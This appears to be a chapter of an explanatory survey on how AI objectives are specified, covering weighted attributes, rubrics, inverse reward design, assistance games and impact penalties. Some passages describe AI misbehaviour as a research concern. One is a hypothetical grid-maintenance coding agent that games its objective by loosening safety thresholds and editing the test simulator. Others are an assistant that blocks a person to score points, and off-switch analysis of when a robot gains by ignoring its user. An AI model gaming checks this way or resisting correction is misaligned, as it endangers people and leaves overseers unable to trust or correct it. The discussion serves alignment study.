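Some systems have the model build the whole formula. *DecisionFlow* (2025) describes a method in which a language model reads an account of a decision, extracts the attributes and constraints, estimates how each option does on each attribute, and supplies the weights. A program then picks the option with the highest total. The result is as easy to inspect as the flat-hunter's table, but the weights are the model's estimates, and the user may never have been asked what a swing is worth. The method also sets any weight below a small threshold to zero. This simplifies a choice among a few ordinary options, but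 under heavier optimisation pressure it recreates the original problem of an omitted attribute.

### Rubrics as utility functions

The marking rubrics that developers use as rewards are structured much like multi-attribute utility, with criteria in place of attributes. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats checking an answer against a known solution as the special case of a rubric with one criterion of weight 1.

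When a criterion is either met or not met, its weight acts as a swing weight. In the earlier rubric for medical advice, explaining the dose (3 points) is worth three fifths as much as naming the warning signs (5 points). The rubric's writer could check this ratio the way the flat-hunter checked her £312.50, by asking whether adding a dose explanation to five answers is worth as much as adding the warning signs to three.

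The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes QuRL, a method that uses material from the web to write a rubric for each open-ended question. It also describes an experiment in which combining checkable answers for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either kind of reward alone. Rubrics and direct checks therefore each seem to catch something the other misses.

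Rubrics miss some things because of their structure. A yes-or-no criterion cannot distinguish an answer that barely names the warning signs from one that explains them clearly enough for a frightened parent to act on them. A rubric also gives no credit for anything its writer did not think of, such as noticing that the patient may be pregnant. If a language model writes the rubrics, the gaps that Simon and Siebert found may carry over into thousands of them.

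Developers can also collect more information from the people who judge answers. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) propose in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that evaluators record why they prefer an answer, whether the preference depends on the situation, and whether the answer affects anyone other than the user. A preference recorded without a reason might reflect accuracy, caution or politeness, and a reward model trained on it cannot distinguish between them.

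### Constraints before preferences

A weighted sum lets a large enough gain on one attribute make up for any loss on another. Suppose an assistant's objective gives usefulness a weight of 0.7 and privacy 0.3. A reply that reveals a colleague's diagnosis scores 1 for usefulness and 0 for privacy, a total of 0.7. A discreet reply scores 0.5 and 1, a total of 0.65, so the assistant reveals the diagnosis. Changing the weights to 0.6 for usefulness and 0.4 for privacy fixes this case. But if the discreet reply scores only 0.3 for usefulness, it totals 0.58 and the revealing reply totals 0.6, so the assistant still reveals the diagnosis.

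Zhou and colleagues propose ranking some requirements above others. The system first works out which constraints apply and discards every option that breaks one. It then chooses the remaining option that scores highest on softer preferences, such as fluency and brevity. If no options remain, or the system cannot tell which constraints apply, it asks a question, refuses or passes the decision to a person.

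They also prove that no choice of weights can replace this step if the score ignores the situation. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a document, and the assistant can write a full one or one with the names removed. The full summary is better if the document is the user's own, and the redacted one is better if it contains someone else's private data. If each summary gets the same scores for usefulness, accuracy and style in both cases, any weighted sum must rank the two summaries the same way both times, and one ranking will be wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not rule out weighted sums in general. A sum can work once the system also represents whose data the document contains, so the proof is a reason to write a fuller objective.

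Zhou and colleagues think a single score is good enough for some tasks, provided it meets three conditions. Its ranking of options must have a correlation of at least ρ with human judgement. The options it selects must break constraints with a probability of at most ε. Under stress, such as unusual or hostile requests, the correlation must not fall, nor the rate of violations rise, by more than set amounts. This test is useful because it checks a proxy objective under conditions the designer did not tune it for. But it relies on human judgements and a list of constraints, so it will not reveal an attribute that both leave out.

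No one has yet tried the proposal as a whole, and Zhou and colleagues expect difficulties. Constraints that are too broad would make a system refuse harmless requests, and the component that decides which constraints apply could fail in unfamiliar situations. Ranking also does not fully avoid trade-offs. Almost all actions carry some risk to privacy or safety, so a practical constraint needs a threshold. Lowering that threshold from a 1% risk to 0.1% will rule out some useful actions, and someone has to decide whether the extra safety is worth losing them.

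### Choices with no right weights

Better elicitation assumes that people have trade-offs to report or can arrive at some. Wang argues that they often have no exact trade-offs. Two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Even if the student knew exactly what he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, he might still find neither option better.

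Philosophers use a small improvement to test whether someone with no preference between two options considers them equal. Suppose the flat-hunter has no preference between her two flats. If she considered them exactly equal, taking £5 off the rent of the cheap flat would make her choose it. If she still has no preference after the discount, she does not consider the flats equal.

A weighted sum cannot represent her position. It gives each flat a number, so either one flat scores higher or they tie, and any improvement to one flat would break the tie. Another common method is to list the Pareto front, which is every option that no alternative beats on one attribute without being worse on another. Both flats could be on that list, but so could a flat that costs £1 less and is an hour further from work, which she would reject at once.

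Wang argues that designers who want a system to balance fairness against efficiency may have no correct ratio to give it, even if every expert they consult agrees about the values involved. Wang also argues that choice data can mislead. If the flat-hunter takes the near flat, the record looks the same whether she preferred it, picked it arbitrarily or talked herself into it. Wang's further point, that people may distrust a system that never finds a choice hard, is the weakest, since, as Wang notes, people have long let ordinary computer programs choose for them without expecting the programs to find choices hard.

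Wang sketches a remedy in which the system has several sets of weights, each a reasonable way to balance the attributes. If one option scores highest under every set, the system chooses it. Otherwise, it treats the choice as hard. Suppose the flat-hunter thinks that anything from 20 to 50 points would be reasonable for noise. At 20 points the near flat leads by 8, and at 50 the cheap flat leads by 13. Cutting the cheap flat's rent by £5 adds only 0.8 points to its total, so which flat scores higher still depends on the weights, as the small-improvement test requires.

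When the system finds a hard choice, it can ask a person, pick at random or, in principle, change its own priorities, as people sometimes do after long thought. Wang doubts that any current technology can change its priorities the way people do, and warns that if a system could revise its objectives, they might drift away from ours. Asking a person works for choosing a flat or an organ allocation policy, but not for a car that might face many hard choices on one journey.

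Wang shows that one exact set of weights does not always capture what a person wants. This is a much weaker objection to elicitation, because the remedy is itself a collection of elicited weights. Wang also questions whether ordinary respondents could report incommensurability, since they would have to distinguish it from indifference and uncertainty. An interviewer can rule out indifference without explaining the concept, by offering the £5 reduction and asking again. Uncertainty is harder to rule out, because someone who is unsure about the flats might also fail to switch.

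### Rankings that contradict themselves

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, makes a more formal objection. Philosophers who study populations have proved that some sets of plausible principles cannot all hold in one consistent ranking. One of the proofs, by Gustaf Arrhenius, compares four populations:

- P is a small population in which everyone is very happy.
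- Q contains the same people, slightly happier, plus a huge number of others whose lives are barely worth living.
- R is as large as Q, but everyone is equally well off, at a level slightly above that of the extra people in Q.
- S is as large as R, and everyone is slightly happier than in R, though their lives are still barely worth living.

Q seems no worse than P, because the original people gained and the extra people have lives worth living. R seems at least as good as Q, because a huge number of people gained and the inequality is gone. S is better than R, because everyone is happier. So S is better than P. But many people also believe that some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. If P is such a population, it is at least as good as S, which is a contradiction.

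Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective that ranks every outcome. Learning the objective from human judgements would not help, because the people giving the judgements hold the same conflicting principles. He suggests an objective that allows some pairs of outcomes to be incomparable, and he proves that one such pair is never enough. Suppose the objective treats S and P as incomparable but keeps the other three comparisons. Those three together imply that S is better than P, so at least one of them must be uncertain too.

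The theorem is sound, but it covers less than the paper's subtitle, "why your AGI should not have a utility function", suggests. It shows that any complete ranking of populations must violate at least one of the principles. It does not rule out such a ranking, and some philosophers accept one of the unwelcome conclusions. It also does not apply to an objective for choosing flats or marking medical answers, which never has to rank populations of different sizes. Eckersley replies that smaller versions of the conflict already arise when hospitals ration care or courts weigh public safety against a prisoner's life. This is plausible, and a good reason to leave some comparisons open in those settings. But a conflict between values does not prove a contradiction, so each setting would need its own proof.

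### The specification trap

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes the broadest case against writing objectives down. He argues that no formal statement of human values, whether a reward, a set of principles or a learned model of preferences, can by itself keep a system aligned as it becomes more capable and meets new situations. He combines three philosophical problems:

- Facts about what people choose do not establish what anyone ought to choose.
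- Human values are many and often incommensurable, so no single scale can represent them.
- AI systems change the world in which they operate, so the concepts in an objective stop fitting it.

Spizzirri argues that the fixes undermine one another. Learning values from data assumes that the data will converge, but conflicting values prevent this. Weighting the conflicting values requires a justification for the weights, which data about choices cannot provide. Any solution must also assume that the concepts will keep their meaning.

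Values cannot be derived from facts alone, and elicitation does not try to do this. The flat-hunter's agent assumes that he should find her a flat she would endorse on reflection, then asks her questions to learn what that is. His assumption is an explicit value judgement. Such a judgement is easy to accept when the person questioned bears the consequences, but it needs more defence when an objective affects people nobody asked.

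The argument from incommensurable values shows that any system that acts will sometimes sacrifice something important without a common scale to justify the sacrifice. The same is true of people, judges and governments, and would be true of the systems Spizzirri prefers, which would develop their values through interaction instead of receiving them from a designer. This part of the argument therefore gives no reason to prefer his approach to a carefully written objective.

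His point about changing concepts is the most serious. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later the system becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that do not match how it reached its answers. "Transparent" could now mean giving clear explanations or giving faithful ones, and the original objective does not distinguish between them. New ratings may not help if raters cannot tell a faithful explanation from a plausible one.

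Elicitors would revise the objective once they noticed the split. Spizzirri calls this a moving trap, because the revised version will go out of date too. But laws and contracts also go out of date, and they still work tolerably well when people revise them faster than circumstances change. How quickly an objective fails, and whether anyone notices in time, are empirical questions that a philosophical argument cannot settle. Spizzirri also says that methods based on written or learned values have great practical worth, and that partial specification, revised over time, may work for the processes and constraints that shape a system. His argument supports a limit on what written objectives can achieve alone, but a fuller objective could still be better than a short one.

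### Weights made during the interview

Elicitors can accept that people often have no weights beforehand and still defend the weights that an interview produces. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that people can sensibly compare values that have no common unit. Someone choosing between a banana and a doughnut cannot measure nutrition against taste, but can choose easily if they are on a diet. Chang thinks that when the reasons for each option are on a par, a person can create a new reason by committing to one option.

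The flat-hunter may do something like this when she sees the figure of £312.50. She thinks about her evenings and her savings and decides that 20 minutes are worth £200. She did not hold that view before the interview, but she now understands and endorses it, and her agent can use it to choose between flats.

A weight made in this way depends on how the questions are asked. People change their answers when they are reminded what else their money could buy, or when they see options together instead of one at a time, so an interviewer should ask in several ways and ask again a week later. If the answers settle between £180 and £220, a single weight will do for most purposes. If they range from £50 to £400, the interviewer should record the whole range, and the system should treat a choice as hard if it depends on which value in the range is used.

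The interviewer can also influence the answers. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people considered a choice between their own advancement and a commitment to someone close to them. Some discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed set of AI-generated considerations. The conversations temporarily shifted people's stated priorities towards themselves. A developer who used a chatbot to collect weights from thousands of users could therefore bias them all in the same direction, and the answers would still look consistent.

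For systems that affect many people, it also matters who helps set the objective. Dobbe and colleagues discuss a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union used it to compare members of Congress with arrest photographs and reported false matches, 40% of which involved people of colour. Amazon replied that the test had used a lower confidence threshold than it recommended for such a sensitive task. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones, and a company's customers may want a different balance from the people whose faces the system scans. Weights based only on the customers' answers would leave out the priorities of the people scanned. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to give affected people ways to object throughout design, training and use.

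Swing weights also depend on the range of options people had in mind when they gave them. The flat-hunter judged commutes between 10 and 50 minutes. If her agent finds a room above her office, the formula extends the scale to a commute of zero and gives it a score of 1.25. At her original weights, cutting the last ten minutes is worth another £156 a month. She might pay that, or she might pay much more to live far from the office. The agent can't tell which from her answers so far.

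## Treating the stated objective as a clue to an unstated one

The flat-hunter's agent could apply her weights as they stand, add £156 a month to the value of the room above her office, and take it for her. Or he could treat the weights as good evidence of her preferences among flats like the ones she had in mind, but weak evidence of what she would think of this one, and ask her before signing anything. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues want AI systems to treat objectives in the second way and stay uncertain about what people want.

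This approach is much easier for designers than writing a complete objective. They only have to write one that works in the situations they have in mind, and they can check it by watching the system in those situations. The system does not treat the objective as reliable elsewhere, so an attribute the designers forgot will not necessarily cause harm when the setting changes.

Better elicitation also cannot always close the gap between the stated objective and the intended one. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) proves that when a designer misunderstands the task or what a robot can do, there may be no reward that both looks right to the designer and produces the expected behaviour. Suppose the designer expects a robot to reach the kitchen without crossing a new carpet, but the only route it can take crosses the carpet. No reward will satisfy both expectations. A robot that inferred what the designer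 expected could stop and ask, while one that only maximised its reward would either cross the carpet or fail to reach the kitchen, depending on which scored higher.

Uncertainty also gives a system a reason to accept correction, which is the subject of *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose a robot assigns a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot first gives the user a chance to switch it off, and she stops only harmful actions, the average rises to 0.6 × 10, or 6. A robot that was certain the action was good would gain nothing by waiting. The gain also depends on the user's judgement. If she made the wrong decision 40% of the time, waiting would also be worth 2, and if she were wrong more often, the robot would do better to ignore her. The paper also finds that making a robot more uncertain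 than necessary reduces the value it produces.

### Inferring the true reward from the written one

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) turn this view into a calculation. They assume that a designer writes a proxy reward with a particular environment in mind, and that the proxy probably leads to good behaviour there. The robot then infers which true rewards would have made the proxy a sensible choice.

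Each route or plan has a list of features φ, such as the number of squares of each kind of terrain. A reward is a list of weights w, one for each feature, and the plan's score is w·φ, the weighted sum. The robot first works out what behaviour the written weights w̃ produce in the environment M̃ that the designer had in mind, and records the average features of that behaviour, φ̃. It then considers each candidate w for the true reward. The chance that a designer who wanted w would have written w̃ is

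P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. At β = 0 the designer writes them at random, and a high β means that the designer almost always picks one that works well. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the candidate's probability before the robot sees the proxy. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written, so a candidate does not become more probable merely because it gives high scores to everything. In one of the paper's approximations, the robot reasons as if it had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour the proxy produces.

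### When lava appears

In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass but doesn't think of lava. Suppose her reward subtracts 1 for each square of dirt and 3 for each square of grass. The map she has in mind offers a route over 8 squares of dirt or a shortcut over 4 squares of grass. The routes score −8 and −12, so the robot takes the dirt, as she wants. Her reward gives lava a weight of zero only because her map has none.

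Suppose the robot considers four candidates for what Alice really wants. For simplicity, β is 1 and she can write only two kinds of proxy, one that leads to the dirt route and one that leads to the grass route. The last two columns give the routes' scores on a new map, where the robot can cross 4 squares of dirt and 2 of lava, or go around the lava on 10 squares of dirt.

| Candidate | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Chance of writing a proxy that leads to the dirt route | Through the lava | Around it |
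|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava is harmless | −1 | −3 | 0 | 98% | −4 | −10 |
| Lava is terrible | −1 | −3 | −50 | 98% | −104 | −10 |
| Lava is wonderful | −1 | −3 | +50 | 98% | 96 | −10 |
| Grass is fine | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2% | −4 | −10 |

The proxy is strong evidence against the last candidate. If Alice had not minded grass, she would probably have written a reward that sent the robot across it. But the proxy is no help in distinguishing between the first three, because they all give the same score to any given route on her map. If all four candidates start out equally likely, the first three end up with a probability of about 33% each, and the last falls below 1%.

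A robot that took Alice's reward literally would drive through the lava, because that route scores −4 and the route around it scores −10. A robot that maximised its average score across the candidates would do the same, because the candidates that make lava terrible and those that make it wonderful cancel out, leaving an average of −4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route whose worst score under any likely candidate is highest. The worst score is −104 through the lava and −10 around it, so the robot goes around.

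The drawback of this caution is that the robot would also have avoided the two strange squares if they had been gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect follow-up questions to the designer to be an important part of the solution.

The worst-case rule also depends on what the robot compares its options with. If it measures every option relative to a standard one, the standard option always scores zero, and the robot will leave it only for an option that scores higher under every candidate objective. In the paper's trials, the average behaviour from the original environment worked best as the reference point. This choice makes sense for avoiding lava, but it biases the robot towards familiar solutions.

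### Tests and a hidden assumption

The paper tested the method on grid maps. The original maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the squares on the new maps were lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava in a smaller share of runs than robots that followed the proxy literally. In another version of the test, two sensors agreed on the original maps, but on some squares of the new maps one indicated the target and the other indicated grass. The robots that used inverse reward design went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

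In the harder versions, the robot had 50 raw measurements for each square and no lava detector. When Alice's reward was a formula over the raw measurements, the robot still avoided the lava, because some weightings that fitted her reward also penalised lava. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

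Lava is an easy omission to handle because it never appeared in Alice's original environment. But people in the experiments on listing objectives often forgot attributes of choices they knew well. When the flat-hunter forgot noise, her formula picked the near flat. A system that assumed the formula worked well for both flats would take the omission as evidence that noise matters little to her, because otherwise the cheap flat would have been the better choice.

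A lower β would weaken this mistaken inference, but also the correct ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their model of designers' errors is simple and hope to extend it to systematic biases. Designers can also provide more evidence by writing a separate reward for each environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) treats all these rewards as clues to one true reward. A designer who considers a flat above a bar on its own may be more likely to remember that noise matters.

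### Games with a hidden objective

Inverse reward design relies on a single clue, the objective written before the system begins work. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already described a more general setting, now called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that stands for what the person wants. Only the person observes θ, so the robot starts with a probability for each possible value and learns more from what the person does.

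In an assistance game, the robot and the person share a reward, so the robot scores well when she gets the coffee she wants. If the robot instead inferred her goal from watching her make coffee every morning and adopted it as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself.

It also gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In an example from the paper, a person wants paperclips, each worth θ to her, and staples, each worth 1 − θ. She can make two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she acted as though the robot were not there, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot could then tell only that θ is probably above 0.5, so it would make 90 paperclips, for a total of 47.84. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.04 less. But if the robot infers that she values both about equally, it makes 50 of each,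 and the total rises to 51.

A person's action works as a signal of what she wants only if the robot expects her to teach. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what a robot should learn from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. In a cooking example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a robot can rule out soup because the person would have picked tomatoes if she had wanted it. If she had not seen the tomatoes, the robot would be wrong to rule out soup.

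### AssistanceZero

Most early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger one, set in a version of the video game Minecraft. A person tries to build a particular house out of blocks, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10, each location can hold one of ten block types (including air), and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

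PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for blocks it placed helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

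AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network takes the history of the game and estimates which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. The program uses these predictions to simulate the results of different actions, then picks one that does well. The researchers trained it with a simulated person, which they built by recording 18 games played by five people and combining imitation of their moves with planning. They then compared the assistant with two others, one trained to predict a builder's moves and one trained further to imitate an expert human helper.

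| Assistant | House completed | Simulated person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's moves | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen real people then built houses alone and with different assistants. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

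These results show that a system can act usefully while uncertain among a vast number of goals. They are weaker evidence that assistance games work better than the way developers now train chatbots, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with a system trained on human preferences. They thought that kind of training would be hard to apply to the game. The assistant also did not have to work out what kind of thing the person wanted. Only the types of blocks and their locations counted, so its uncertainty covered every attribute in the reward.

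### When to ask

Later work has brought assistance games to language models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant called REVOIR that decides whether to ask a question or act. A language model proposes several readings of a request and gives each a weight. It then simulates how the user might answer a question, how the weights would change, and how much better the next action would be. The assistant asks only if this improvement exceeds the penalty assigned to asking.

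Suppose two readings are equally likely, the right action is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 2, and asking a question subtracts 1. Acting at once is worth 6 on average and asking is worth 9, so the assistant should ask. But suppose the user can correct a wrong action, the assistant then gets it right, and the correction also subtracts 1. Acting first is then worth 9.5 on average, which makes it better than asking, even though the assistant is just as uncertain as before.

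On a household planning task, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked, by about 6 percentage points. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. Language models played the users in these tests, and real people might answer less clearly.

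*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly. It gives the first efficient algorithms with a performance guarantee for these games. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would have earned. The paper also proves that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction.

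### What pairwise comparisons leave out

Developers often use another kind of clue, which is people's choices between pairs of outputs. A common formula for learning a reward r from these choices is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Suppose flat a has a reward of 8 and flat b a reward of 7, based on everything the agent knows about. The difference is 1, so people should choose a about 73% of the time. Now suppose both flats are under a flight path, which the agent's records do not mention, and the aircraft noise lowers each reward by 5. The true rewards are 3 and 2, but the difference is still 1, so people still choose a about 73% of the time. They would do the same if the noise lowered each reward by 50.

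A harm common to both options therefore never appears in the data. A million comparisons between flats under the flight path would give a very precise estimate of the difference between them but no information about the noise, even if the people comparing the flats were well aware of the noise.

The omission matters when a different option appears. Flat c scores 6 on the attributes in the records and is in a quiet district. A reward model trained on the earlier choices would predict that people choose c over a only 12% of the time. Flat c has a true value of 6 and flat a has a true value of 3, so people who know about the noise would choose c 95% of the time.

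Letting people choose neither flat, an option worth 0 to them, can reveal how much the noise matters. If the noise lowers flat a's value by 5, the flat is worth 3 and they will take it 95% of the time. If the noise lowers its value by 10, the flat is worth −2 and they will take it only 12% of the time. The choices must include an option without the shared harm, which may be difficult if every output a model produces has the same fault.

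Inverse reward design has the same limitation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding the same amount of any feature to every option in the original environment leaves the inferred rewards unchanged. But a system that tracks its uncertainty handles this better than one with a single score for each flat. If its candidate reward functions assign different penalties to aircraft noise, the comparisons don't change their probabilities, and the system can detect that it should ask about a quiet flat.

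### Attributes the system cannot represent

The last remedy works only if the system already has an attribute for aircraft noise, and this requirement is the main objection to the whole approach. Suppose Alice's robot has no way to describe lava and registers it as dirt. The direct route now looks like 6 squares of dirt and scores −6 under all four candidates, while the detour scores −10, so even the worst-case rule sends the robot into the lava. The robot also has no reason to ask Alice anything, because no answer it can interpret would change its choice. For the same reason, it gains nothing by letting her switch it off.

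More evidence of the usual kind cannot make up for a missing candidate, because Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's starting probability by how well it fits the evidence, and a missing candidate starts at zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say they cannot expect their method to work well unless the candidates include a reasonable approximation to the true reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that assistance games replace the problem of specifying a reward with the problem of specifying the starting probabilities.

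The replacement is still an improvement when designers know which attributes matter but are unsure of the weights. Saying that a minute of commuting is worth between £5 and £30 a month is much easier than giving the right figure. But the replacement offers little protection if nobody has represented an attribute that matters.

A system can sometimes detect that its candidate objectives are inadequate. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) considers a person who physically corrects a robot. If none of the robot's candidate objectives explains the correction well, the robot should learn little from it. To do this, the robot estimates β, which represents how closely the person's behaviour fits an objective, from the corrections instead of using a value fixed in advance.

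Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup and considers two possible objectives: the person wants the cup low, or she wants it high. She actually wants it away from her laptop, so she pushes the arm sideways and, by accident, slightly down. A push straight down scores 1 if she wants the cup low and −1 if she wants it high. Her push scores 0.3 and −0.3, respectively. A push straight up scores −1 and 1, and a push sideways and slightly up scores −0.3 and 0.3. The robot assumes the chance of each push is proportional to exp(β × score).

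If the robot fixes β at 3, it concludes with 86% probability that she wants the cup low. But someone who wanted it low would probably have pushed straight down. Averaged over the two candidates, her actual push had only about a 6% chance at β = 3, compared with 25% at β = 0, where she chooses among the four pushes at random. A robot that starts with equal odds on β = 3 and β = 0 therefore favours β = 0, and is only 57% confident that she wants the cup low.

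In the paper's experiments, this approach significantly reduced unintended learning from irrelevant corrections while still learning from relevant ones. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) presents a general framework for both corrections and full demonstrations, and identifies two serious limits. First, a poor fit could mean that an objective is missing or that the robot has the wrong model of how people act, and the method cannot distinguish between the two. Second, when a robot has a rich set of candidate objectives, one may fit the correction fairly well by chance, so the robot mistakes a missing objective for a little noise.

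Detection also depends on someone making a correction. The person with the laptop was there to push the arm. But if nobody notices the harm in a system's plan, nobody will correct it, and the system's candidate objectives may still fit all the evidence.

### Widening the set

Supporters can reply that designers don't have to write the list of attributes by hand. A system could learn features from raw data, as Alice's robot in effect did when it used the 50 measurements to avoid lava. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the candidates for the true reward don't have to come from the set of rewards a designer can write. Alice could write a simple formula about dirt and grass, and her robot could consider much more complicated rewards that she might have meant by it.

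Richer features need more data, though. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* suggests using learned features to extend a robot's candidate objectives, but warns that one correction is very little evidence of which attribute is missing. The push at the cup, for example, might be about the laptop, the edge of the table or the person's sleeve.

A system can add candidate goals more directly by using language. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes assistance games in which the set of goals can grow, shrink and change during a conversation. Someone might ask a shopping assistant for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12 people, and later mention that it must be dairy-free. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals, including some the person only implied, and discards unlikely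 ones. In one version, it compares the sets in pairs and keeps those that win often enough. In tests on shopping, household robotics and coding, the method matched users' intentions better than systems that did not track goals explicitly.

This method counters the claim that a system must have every goal listed at the start. It helps less with trade-offs, because the reward in this game is the number of current goals the system satisfies, so buying the right brand of flour counts as much as leaving out the dairy. Ma and colleagues also say that their method is a practical approximation and isn't guaranteed to find the right goals.

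A standard assistance game treats θ as fixed, but Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems, like interviewers, help to shape what people want. If the flat-hunter's agent asks whether living above the office would make it hard to stop working, she may start to care about that, and the agent would record it as something she had wanted all along.

Words also add to the set only the attributes that a person or the language model mentions. A model could easily suggest dairy for a cake or late working for a room above an office, because people have written about both. For a novel solution, the important attribute may be one that nobody has yet had reason to describe. The agent would then be as confident as the robot that registered lava as dirt, and asking more questions about the attributes he already knew would not help.

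## Limiting how far the system optimises

A longer list won't include an attribute that nobody has thought of, and a system's questions may never uncover it. A designer can still limit the damage by accepting that the objective is incomplete and stopping the system from optimising that objective fully.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its objective is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. A highly capable agent could reduce the count by loosening the thresholds, then pass the tests by editing the simulator, leaving the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that did nothing would leave the grid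 as safe as before, and one that acted at random would struggle to get any change accepted.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that designers cannot tell in advance how much optimisation is too much. Improving a proxy objective may give people more of what they want up to a point, then less. To find that point, designers would need to know how the proxy differs from what they want, but they cannot write that difference down. Maier and colleagues therefore recommend leaving a safety margin by stopping training early or using a model with too little capacity to optimise further.

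Their argument is a good reason to have a margin, but designers cannot use it to decide how wide the margin should be. If they don't know where the breaking point is, they cannot be sure that training stopped before it. Most proposals for limits try to avoid this problem by measuring how far a system departs from something people already accept, such as the state of a room before a robot entered it or the behaviour of careful human workers.

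### Penalising change

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted a powerful system to make a few more paperclips without disrupting anything else. They proposed the objective

U = u − μR

where u is the score for the task, R measures the system's impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact counts. They cap u at a level that is fairly easy to reach, so the system cannot justify an enormous impact by making an enormous number of paperclips.

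R is the largest difference that switching on the system makes to the probability of any combination of values of millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. To measure R, the system compares the world it expects with the world as it would be if nobody had ever managed to switch it on. The variables need not matter in themselves. The hope is that a system could not take over the world without disturbing some of them, so the designer does not need to know which attributes are missing from u.

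The comparison uses probabilities because small actions can have large effects by chance. Suppose the system makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by one vote. The breakfast changed the election, but nobody could have predicted this, so it should add little to R.

Later work replaced the billions of variables with a measure of what a system can still do. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty β·d from the reward at each step. The deviation d compares the current state s with a baseline state s′:

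d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Here N is the number of possible states, and R(x; y) is how easily the system can get from state x to state y, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (immediate). The formula gives the average loss of reachability and does not count gains.

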